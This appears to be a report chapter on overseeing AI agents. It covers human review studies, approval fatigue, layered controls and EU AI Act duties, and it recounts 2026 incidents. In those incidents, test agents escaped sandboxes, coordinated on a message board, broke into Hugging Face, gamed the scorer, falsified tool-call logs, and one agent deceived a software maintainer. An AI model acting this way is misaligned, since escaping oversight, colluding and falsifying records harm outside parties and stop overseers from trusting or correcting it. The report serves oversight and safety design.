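| Tested for a plausible fault, but not the one in the code | 5 |
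| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six reviews consisted of the compulsory check alone. In most of the others that failed, the participant did extra work that could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, recalculating a payment from the stored record can't reveal a zero missing from that record.

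Skill seemed to help, as beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Fixing a defect itself takes time, so this doesn't prove that longer reviews find more defects.

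The 39 per cent catch rate is specific to this study. Success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, and a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which is probably far more than most reviewers meet at work. Reviewers who seldom see a fault might look less carefully, but one participant admitted to making less effort in the study because the tasks felt low-stakes.

### Showing reviewers more evidence

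If reviewers don't look in the right place, a better display might direct them to it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Their agent operates a web browser and lists its steps beside screenshots.

The first study used this ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

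In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three kinds of summary. They identified 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

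The researchers then built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display, with links to the evidence for each item. Twelve new participants made 48 judgements with the new display and 48 with the old one.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

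People may have worked faster, but they were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident in their mistakes. The study had too few participants to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's account, so a requirement got one even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. The scan at the benefits office would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the agent's account.

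### Do reviewers become less careful over time?

Hour-long experiments can't show what happens after months of approvals. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. The approval rate rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths. But 28 per cent of reviewers became less likely to approve.

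Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, so we can't tell from the rise in approvals whether more errors got past reviewers. The rise does look like people learning to click "approve", but better code could also explain it. Suppose 28 of every 100 early submissions are good and reviewers approve exactly those, and later they approve 42 of every 100. If the agents have improved and 42 are now good, reviewers could still be approving only good code. If only 28 are good, at least 14 of the approved submissions are faulty.

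The drop in comments doesn't settle the question either. The reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues interpret this as declining effort, but better code also gives reviewers less to comment on.

Approvals of agent-written code rose even though submissions didn't get smaller. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The rise also tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts against the idea that updates to the agents explain all of it. However, developers may learn with experience which tasks an agent does well and give it more of those. To find out whether reviewers missed more errors, someone would have to trace later defects back to the approvals or plant known errors in the code.

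### When more review makes a system less safe

Approval fatigue suggests that asking for more approvals could backfire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with software that decides which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. The reviewer starts the day fresh and gets worse after a certain number of reviews. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the chance of catching a harmful action on the $n$th review is

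$$r(n)=\max\bigl(0.2,\ 1-0.02\times\max(0,\,n-25)\bigr)$$

The reviewer catches every harmful action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points per review, to 60 per cent at the 45th and 20 per cent at the 65th, where it stays.

Suppose the benefits agent takes 100 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. The software sends the most suspicious actions to a caseworker in the order they occur, and the harmful actions are spread evenly among those it sends.

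| Actions sent for review | Harmful actions among them | Average chance of catching each | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 4.4 |

The last column includes harmful actions that the software never sent for review. Going from 25 reviews to 40 helps because the caseworker sees two more harmful actions while still fairly alert. Reviewing all 100 adds only one more harmful action and 59 harmless ones, and the harmless ones tire the caseworker before some of the harmful ones arrive.

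This depends on the software choosing well. If it picked 40 actions at random, they would contain about four harmful ones, and the caseworker would do better to review everything. It would also help if the caseworker could see the most suspicious actions first. Extra reviews at the end of the day could then only help, since even a tired reviewer catches one harmful action in five. But when an agent needs permission to continue, it often can't wait for someone to sort the day's requests.

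An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the software sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40 per cent of the time. When it sent only 26 per cent, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan measured how a language model scored the risk of 125 realistic actions, which one person had labelled by hand. Turan simulated the reviewer's fatigue and assumed the capacity, the rate of decline and the 20 per cent floor. The three "reviewers" whose disagreements Turan reports were also language models, playing cautious, pragmatic and strict roles. The simulation shows that more review can reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way, but nobody has yet fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers of agents'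 actions.

### What only a person would notice

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28 silent defects, all of which had passed the automatic checks. Without those reviewers, the faulty code would have gone ahead in every case. A reviewer who misses more than half of such errors may therefore still be worth having, as long as nobody weakens the other controls assuming the reviewer will catch everything.

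People also know things that nobody has written down. The price of an aquarium pass depended on whether the family lived in Washington state, which only the user could know. The agent assumed the family lived elsewhere, but just two of the 12 participants noticed, one of them because the agent asked. Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing some results, so an answer that was right at first could later be wrong.

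A benefits claimant's record might show steady wages from a bakery that closed last month. A caseworker who lives nearby knows about the closure, but no other check in the pipeline would catch the error, because the figures are in range, the file has a valid signature and the model has applied the rules correctly. Robodebt lost much of this kind of knowledge when it cut back compliance officers' checks.

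The caseworker can use such knowledge only if the approval screen shows the relevant fact. To give the caseworker a chance to object, the screen has to name the bakery as the employer instead of showing only "£200".

### How to make review stronger

Reviewing by risk means focusing people's attention on the cases where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm. The office might send a caseworker every proposal to stop a payment and any other case the software flags as uncertain. Wang and colleagues cite a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and the other 29.6 per cent. For 1,000 claims, the second system would need 96 fewer reviews.

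The approach depends on how accurate the risk score is. On Turan's deliberately difficult examples, the software could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly all the safe ones for review too. Most scoring software would also rate the dropped zero as routine. The office should therefore also review a random sample of low-risk claims to see how often the score is wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by planting known mistakes in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. If a caseworker caught 12 out of 20, their true catch rate would probably be between about 40 and 80 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, but the office can learn even less from approvals. The payment tool would have to recognise the planted claims and refuse to pay them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the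 results to judge staff.

It is less clear whether planted errors also keep people alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people. If the effect does fade that quickly, an occasional planted error would do little to keep anyone alert. The effect of feedback may last longer. After participants saw their results halfway through, their success rate rose from 28 per cent to 51 per cent, though practice could also explain the improvement.

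In a blind second judgement, a reviewer decides before seeing the answer given by the model or another reviewer. A caseworker could calculate the payment from the form and only then see the model's figure, or a second caseworker could calculate it without knowing what the first decided. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems designed this way.

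A second reviewer adds less than one might expect when some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all errors are as hard as the hardest task in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where 8 per cent of attempts succeeded, and half are as easy as the easiest, at 75 per cent. One reviewer catches 41.5 per cent on average. If two reviewers worked independently on each error, they would catch

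$$\frac{(1-0.92^2)+(1-0.25^2)}{2}\approx 0.55$$

or 55 per cent. Someone who knew only the average would have predicted 66 per cent. The second reviewer mostly catches easy errors that the first happened to miss. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as a phone call to the claimant, would probably help more with the hard ones.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of an agent's work, and taking a second look when one person has approved many items in a row. They tested neither measure. Rotation might prevent careless habits, but it could also replace the caseworker who knows about the bakery with one who doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a different rotation, with people alternating between checking the AI's work and doing the same work without it. The office could have each caseworker calculate payments by hand one day a week,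 which would keep their skills up without moving them to another town's claims. This would also slow the office down, so managers would have to lower the daily target.

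## Do several controls together stop a model that works around them?

Data checks, logs, access limits and human review each miss some failures, so most organisations use several of them at once. Suppose three controls each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the chance that a harmful action gets past all three is

$$0.1^3=0.001$$

or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose a fifth of each control's misses have one shared cause, which defeats all three controls together. That cause alone lets through 2 per cent of harmful actions. Each control also misses 8 per cent for reasons of its own, so the total is about

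$$0.2\times0.1+0.08^3\approx0.0205$$

or 2 per cent, some twenty times worse. A fourth control with the same weakness would hardly change this figure, because the shared cause would defeat it too. Halving the shared part would bring the total down to about 1.1 per cent, even with only three controls.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several controls at once. In the benefits office, a range rule, a monitor and a caseworker might each check a proposed payment, but if they read the same joined record, a zero dropped from that record gets past all three. Showing the caseworker the original scan would help more than adding another check of the record.

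The office could test for shared causes by planting 100 errors of various kinds and counting how many get past every check. The chance that at least one would is about 10 per cent if the misses are independent, and about 87 per cent with the shared cause.

In the psychologist James Reason's well-known Swiss cheese model, each layer of control is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. The holes open, close and move as conditions change, and an accident happens when they line up in every slice. Some holes come from mistakes by people close to the accident. Others come from "latent conditions", flaws that designers or managers created earlier, perhaps without anyone noticing. One latent condition can put a hole in the same place in several slices.

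An agent, unlike a hurricane, may look for gaps in the controls. If it can pass on what it learns, other agents can start with a method that has already worked.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI describes running the agents in sandboxes, computer environments meant to be isolated from everything else. It had turned off the filters it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

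The agents had no direct internet connection, so they got the software packages they needed from an internal package store, where many of them shared a login. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never meant to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
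|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents left notes for one another in the store and, by 26 May, reached the internet through it | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the store | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to the run and found the notes; on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it |
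| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the store | Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 5–7 July | | OpenAI blocked the weakness it had found, removed the shared login from new runs, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Agents found another way to the internet, started a new message board and found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online | |
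| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Agents took over more of OpenAI's own research systems | After another alert, OpenAI stopped the test and linked its agents to the intrusion |

The monitoring tool gave OpenAI a chance to stop the run on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. Responders knew then that agents were using the store as a message board. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders of incident detection and response did not know about the board or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a security weakness and fixed it, but agents could still communicate through the store.

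The new fixes held for only a few hours. The earliest runs that outside investigators examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, places the missed chance even earlier, saying that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI does describe explicit advice against stopping a run, but that advice came a month later, and the May activity happened during training. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

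The two companies connected their investigations through records that each had kept separately. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and its own investigation had turned up an OpenAI server name.

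### The shared cause at OpenAI

OpenAI had several controls, but too many of them depended on the package store. The store was the permitted exception to the ban on internet access, and supposedly isolated agents could also leave each other messages there. On 9 July, the network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the store.

The shared login, which OpenAI had chosen to make the store easy to use, was a latent condition that agents turned into administrator access in June. Least privilege would have meant giving each run its own, narrower login. That might have prevented the June takeover, but agents got out again in July, after OpenAI had removed the shared login from new runs. The larger problem was that so many runs could reach one powerful service.

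Detection wasn't fully separate from the other controls either. On 19 July, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with the tool meant to detect the intrusion.

Some controls limited the damage. Hugging Face denied some of the agents' requests for wider access, and a code change the agents proposed never reached the live service. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, whose names and files suggested links to the tests.

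OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several independent controls, covering prevention, detection and damage limitation. It now puts risky runs behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider computer cluster. It also aims to stop agents from changing their own network limits. These measures address the common cause more directly than another filter would. Two layers can still fail together, for example if one administrator's account controls both.

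Banks have responded in a similar way. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that several banks now limit how long their own agents can work and keep passwords and records out of the agents' reach. OpenAI's tests give some support for the time limit, since agents that worked longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. But the limit might also stop an agent before it finishes a hard but legitimate task.

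### How one agent's idea spread

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

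One agent started the main message board on 8 July, after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted on it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack.

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices in the same situation, so their judgements are not independent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, and no agent told one. One agent did refuse to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher.

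The test itself gave the agents a reason to look for another way to pass. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx47$$

times as likely to come up as a solved one.

METR concluded that most of the attackers wanted information about the program that would score their answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. The attack was largely an attempt to get around this check. OpenAI had not included it, so an agent could have passed by just submitting the answer.

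Filtering out the impossible tasks, an ordinary data check, would probably have removed much of the agents' motive. But the agents' response to the faulty data was very unusual, and a model that reported an impossible task and stopped would also have prevented the intrusion.

### Did agents falsify the records?

Agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, mainly to make it look as if they had obtained their answers properly. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which agents had falsified the record of some tool calls.

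These falsifications were all small and easy to spot, and seemed to be tests of the method. METR found no case in which an agent used one to hide a serious action or managed to delete earlier entries. But it couldn't rule out subtler falsifications, which would be harder to find.

OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, or OpenAI may have meant that no falsification misled its graders and monitors. Neither is obvious. METR said that a scoring model, if there had been one, would probably have read a transcript like those METR received. The two reports came out on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. OpenAI could settle the question by saying which record each group read and checking METR's 96 cases against it.

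METR's own investigation also had a common-cause problem. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in six days, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although this model had taken part in the attack. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description. The model's analysis did not make the deception clear. When METR asked for a second analysis, another copy of the model suggested that the first copy had overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the submission. METR found no evidence that the model lied on purpose but could not rule this out.

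The same problem can affect any monitor built from a model similar to the one it watches. If both models tend to treat approval from other agents as permission, the monitor may allow the actions it is meant to stop. An independent record of what happened, which the agents can't tamper with, would at least let people check the monitor's judgement.

### An hour to contain, three days to notice

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. To see what a capable attacker could do, AISI had the developers' cyber filters switched off and gave the agents internet access, so they could reach the outside world without escaping from a sandbox.

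Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several false identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person by an agent that nobody had specifically told to deceive.

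| Control | How it performed |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Did not specifically forbid the agents to use the internet this way or to deceive people; in some runs, mistakes made the task seem impossible within the rules |
| Network limits | Allowed internet access by design |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began |
| Response | Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert |
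| Outside review | A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in a secure environment |

AISI's staff began investigating the alert within minutes, and they had the authority to stop every run. At OpenAI in June, an alert also led people to the right test, but they let the test continue. Most of AISI's delay came before the alert, because nobody had built real-time monitoring for this exercise.

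The maintainer was an independent control, who used different information from AISI's monitors and had no reason to trust the agent. But AISI had not arranged this protection, and the maintainer had never agreed to be part of a test. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. It is now adding detailed network limits, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

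### Later disclosures

Other developers had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had accessed the systems of three real organisations during tests. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* attributes this to a misconfigured test environment that gave the models internet access. It also lists a similar case with Google's Gemini and the Australian case from June, in which an OpenAI agent accessed a government portal for Medicare statistics.

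When OpenAI updated *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* in September, the Hugging Face intrusion was still the most severe case of its kind that it had identified. In October, the company disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the four critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

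On 20 September, an agent got out of its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, an early test of the controls that OpenAI introduced after July. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its safeguards. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested this claim.

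If it is true, the new monitor worked but the stop came late. In its August plan, OpenAI aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false before they were expected to pause the activity. Two hours is twice as long as the two steps should take. The plan also included software to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert, but OpenAI was still building it in August.

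The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during tests, though it had publicly reported only 27. Not all of the losses were successful attacks, and this figure, too, is unproven. But if most incidents never become public, the published ones are weak evidence of how often controls fail or succeed.

### The same model in a different setting

People who want safety to rest on the whole system can cite a test from after the July incident. OpenAI ran models through ExploitGym again and measured how often they compromised systems outside their task. It reports that this rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models run with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for its products.

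The result suggests that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on its setting, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and calls the experiments preliminary. It says in one place that it used the set-up for ChatGPT, and in another that it used the set-up for Codex, its programming agent. It also doesn't give the rates before and after, so a reader can't tell whether the tendency fell from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

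The comparison also doesn't separate the system from the model as cleanly as it seems to. A large part of the production set-up is a system prompt that tells the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm. The prompt works only if the model follows it, which depends on training, whereas a network block works even when the model ignores its instructions. OpenAI's figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each kind of measure.

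A hundredfold improvement for each agent can still leave a large group of agents dangerous. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Suppose there are 20,000, and 5 per cent of them would attack an outside system. That makes 1,000 attackers. Reducing the rate by a factor of 100 would leave about 10. If the agents acted independently, the chance of at least one attacker would be

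$$1-(1-0.0005)^{20{,}000}\approx0.99995$$

Ten attackers would probably do less damage than 1,000, and they might never find each other. But the main message board started with one agent, so an operator can't judge the risk from the rate for a single agent.

OpenAI also tested two monitors on records of the incident. It says its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. It also says its new monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. Both claims are plausible, but unlike the agent in the records, a live agent might change its approach after the first blocked action. Staff had also already received an alert two weeks before the intrusion, so another would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

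### Different models in the same setting

The case for working on the model first is that models behave differently under the same controls. AISI's July exercise gives some evidence of this. Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. The other five models took none in 44 combined runs.

Counting runs is fairer than counting actions, because one agent can take many connected actions. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. The rates are then 9 out of 43 runs (21 per cent) for Mythos 5 and 1 out of 35 (3 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone to this behaviour and the runs were independent, a split at least this lopsided against Mythos 5 would happen less than 2 per cent of the time.

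The runs were not independent, however. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them, so a single agent's decision could have affected several of the nine runs. Some runs also had faulty instructions, and these runs may not have been split evenly between the two models. AISI had designed the runs to compare two versions of its exercise rather than the two models.

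The Hugging Face incident can't fill this gap. METR found that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI did not publish how many agents it launched on each, so these shares don't show what fraction of each model's agents took part.

AISI later ran a simulation that avoided some of these problems, because nothing the agents did could reach the real world. The Next Web (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. OpenAI's cyber filters were off, and the tests used a pre-release version of Astra.

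That is a ratio of nearly five, but completing an attack takes both ability and inclination, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried as often as the other model but failed more. AISI would have to compare how often each model began an attack to separate the two. A model might also behave differently if it recognised the simulation, so the percentages may not carry over to real use. The result still matters to deployers, because controls that were good enough for last year's model may face several times as many successful attacks from its replacement.

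### How much each part matters

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after July | The model | Research set-up to production set-up | More than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems |
| AISI, July | Open internet, filters off | Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsanctioned actions in 21% or 3% of runs |
| AISI, September | Simulation, filters off | GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol | Completed attacks in 29.2% or 6.3% of runs |

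The hundredfold and nearly fivefold differences don't show that the system matters about 20 times as much as the model. OpenAI compared a deliberately bare setting with a full production setting, whereas AISI compared advanced models that had all had some safety training. Comparing a well-trained model with one that had no safety training might show a much larger effect. The three tests also counted different things.

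A good test would put several models through the same solvable tasks in several settings, with enough runs of each combination to show whether a control that works with one model also works with another. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a similar test for prompt injection and found that a control that greatly protected an older model helped the newest one little. For agents that go beyond their task on their own, the effect could go the other way, since a more capable model may find a weakness in the controls that an older one missed.

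Even such a test would treat the model and its setting as separate, which they weren't in the OpenAI case. OpenAI says the agents that set up the July message board ran on a model trained while the earlier board and its route to the internet were open. During training, models sometimes earned rewards for using tools and routes that their tasks did not allow. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this kind of probing became more common over time. The gap in the training controls had probably helped teach the model to look for ways around controls.

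Training meant to make a model safer can have side effects too. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company thought the behaviour might come from training to resist prompt injections, but wasn't sure. If so, a fix inside the model had created a new fault, and if the agent had run the programs, only a control outside the model, such as a limit on who may receive the agent's emails, could have been relied on to stop the copies.

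## Who must run these controls, and can outsiders check them?

The benefits office can check its own data, limit its agent's access and train its caseworkers, but it can't see how the developer runs the model. When Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers in 2025, customers could notice worse answers, but only Anthropic had the records needed to explain them.

### What a deployer needs from the developer

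| What the office needs | What it could do with it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a new model version | Rerun its own tests before the change | The office learns about the change from wrong payments |
| The developer's logs of the office's requests | Find out which version and filters handled a claim | Nobody at the office can tell a fault in the model from a fault in its own software |
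| Access to monitoring | See whether a filter blocked a request or an alert involved its agent | The office knows only what the developer chooses to tell it |
| A list of known weaknesses | Check for those first | The office discovers them one claimant at a time |

The developer depends on the office too, because only the office can find out whether a payment was right.

Version notices matter because small changes are hard to spot in daily work. Suppose an update doubles the model's error rate from 2 to 4 per cent, and staff check a random sample of 50 claims each week. After the update, the chance that a week's sample contains no more than one error is

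$$0.96^{50}+50\times0.04\times0.96^{49}\approx0.40$$

so 40 per cent of weeks would look normal. If the office knew about the update in advance, it could run the new version on its 500 stored claims and see about 20 errors instead of 10 before anyone lost money.

How much a deployer can ask for depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where one organisation governs every agent, settings where several agree on common rules, and open settings with no common authority. The office could require version notices from its own supplier and perhaps from other agencies that share a platform with it, but not from anyone in an open setting.

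### How EU law separates models from systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. Its main roles don't quite match "developer" and "deployer". In the current text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

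If the benefits office were in the EU and bought a finished payment system, the seller would be the provider. If the office built the system around another company's model, it would be both provider and deployer, with many more duties. Another law firm, CMS, gives a similar example in *General-purpose AI models*. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and sells it under its own brand becomes the provider of that system. The think tank CERRE points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often more complicated than these roles allow.

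Companies that supply general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to developers who build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These rules have applied since August 2025. They mostly cover the model, so a company could follow all of them without knowing that a benefits office using its model had dropped a zero from a figure.

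Some rules extend to the developer's own controls. Delaney and colleagues describe the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with EU law. Signatories must protect against sabotage by their own staff or models, and tell the European Commission's AI Office how they use a model to develop or oversee other models.

However, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but it isn't clear that a test counts as real-world when agents escape from it. Delaney and colleagues say the Act doesn't specify whether its rules on systemic risk cover a company's internal use of a model.

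### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The Act's strictest rules for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, so the office's system would almost certainly qualify. Five of the Act's articles cover the controls discussed so far.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10: data governance | Provider | Use data for training and testing that are relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors |
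| 12: record-keeping | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| 14: human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 19: provider's logs | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26: use of the system | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, check input data, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

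None of these articles clearly deals with the dropped zero. Article 10 covers training and testing data, not the claims that arrive later. *Article 26*, as the European Commission publishes it, covers live data, but only data the deployer controls, which must be "relevant and sufficiently representative". A figure of £30 is relevant even when it should be £300. Other rules partly fill this gap, since Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. But an office could work through all five articles and still not compare weekly earnings with the four-week total.

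*Article 12*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For a benefits system, the provider has to work out what to log. In Dai and colleagues' tests, a second record kept outside the system exposed the false logs, but the article doesn't require one.

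*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to check what. At the benefits office, a log might record that caseworker 12 clicked "approve" but not whether they had opened the scan.

Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. If the office reviews each claim once a year but keeps logs for only six months, it will have deleted the records for half of the payments it is reviewing. The Act requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so the office should keep the logs longer, unless data protection law prevents it.

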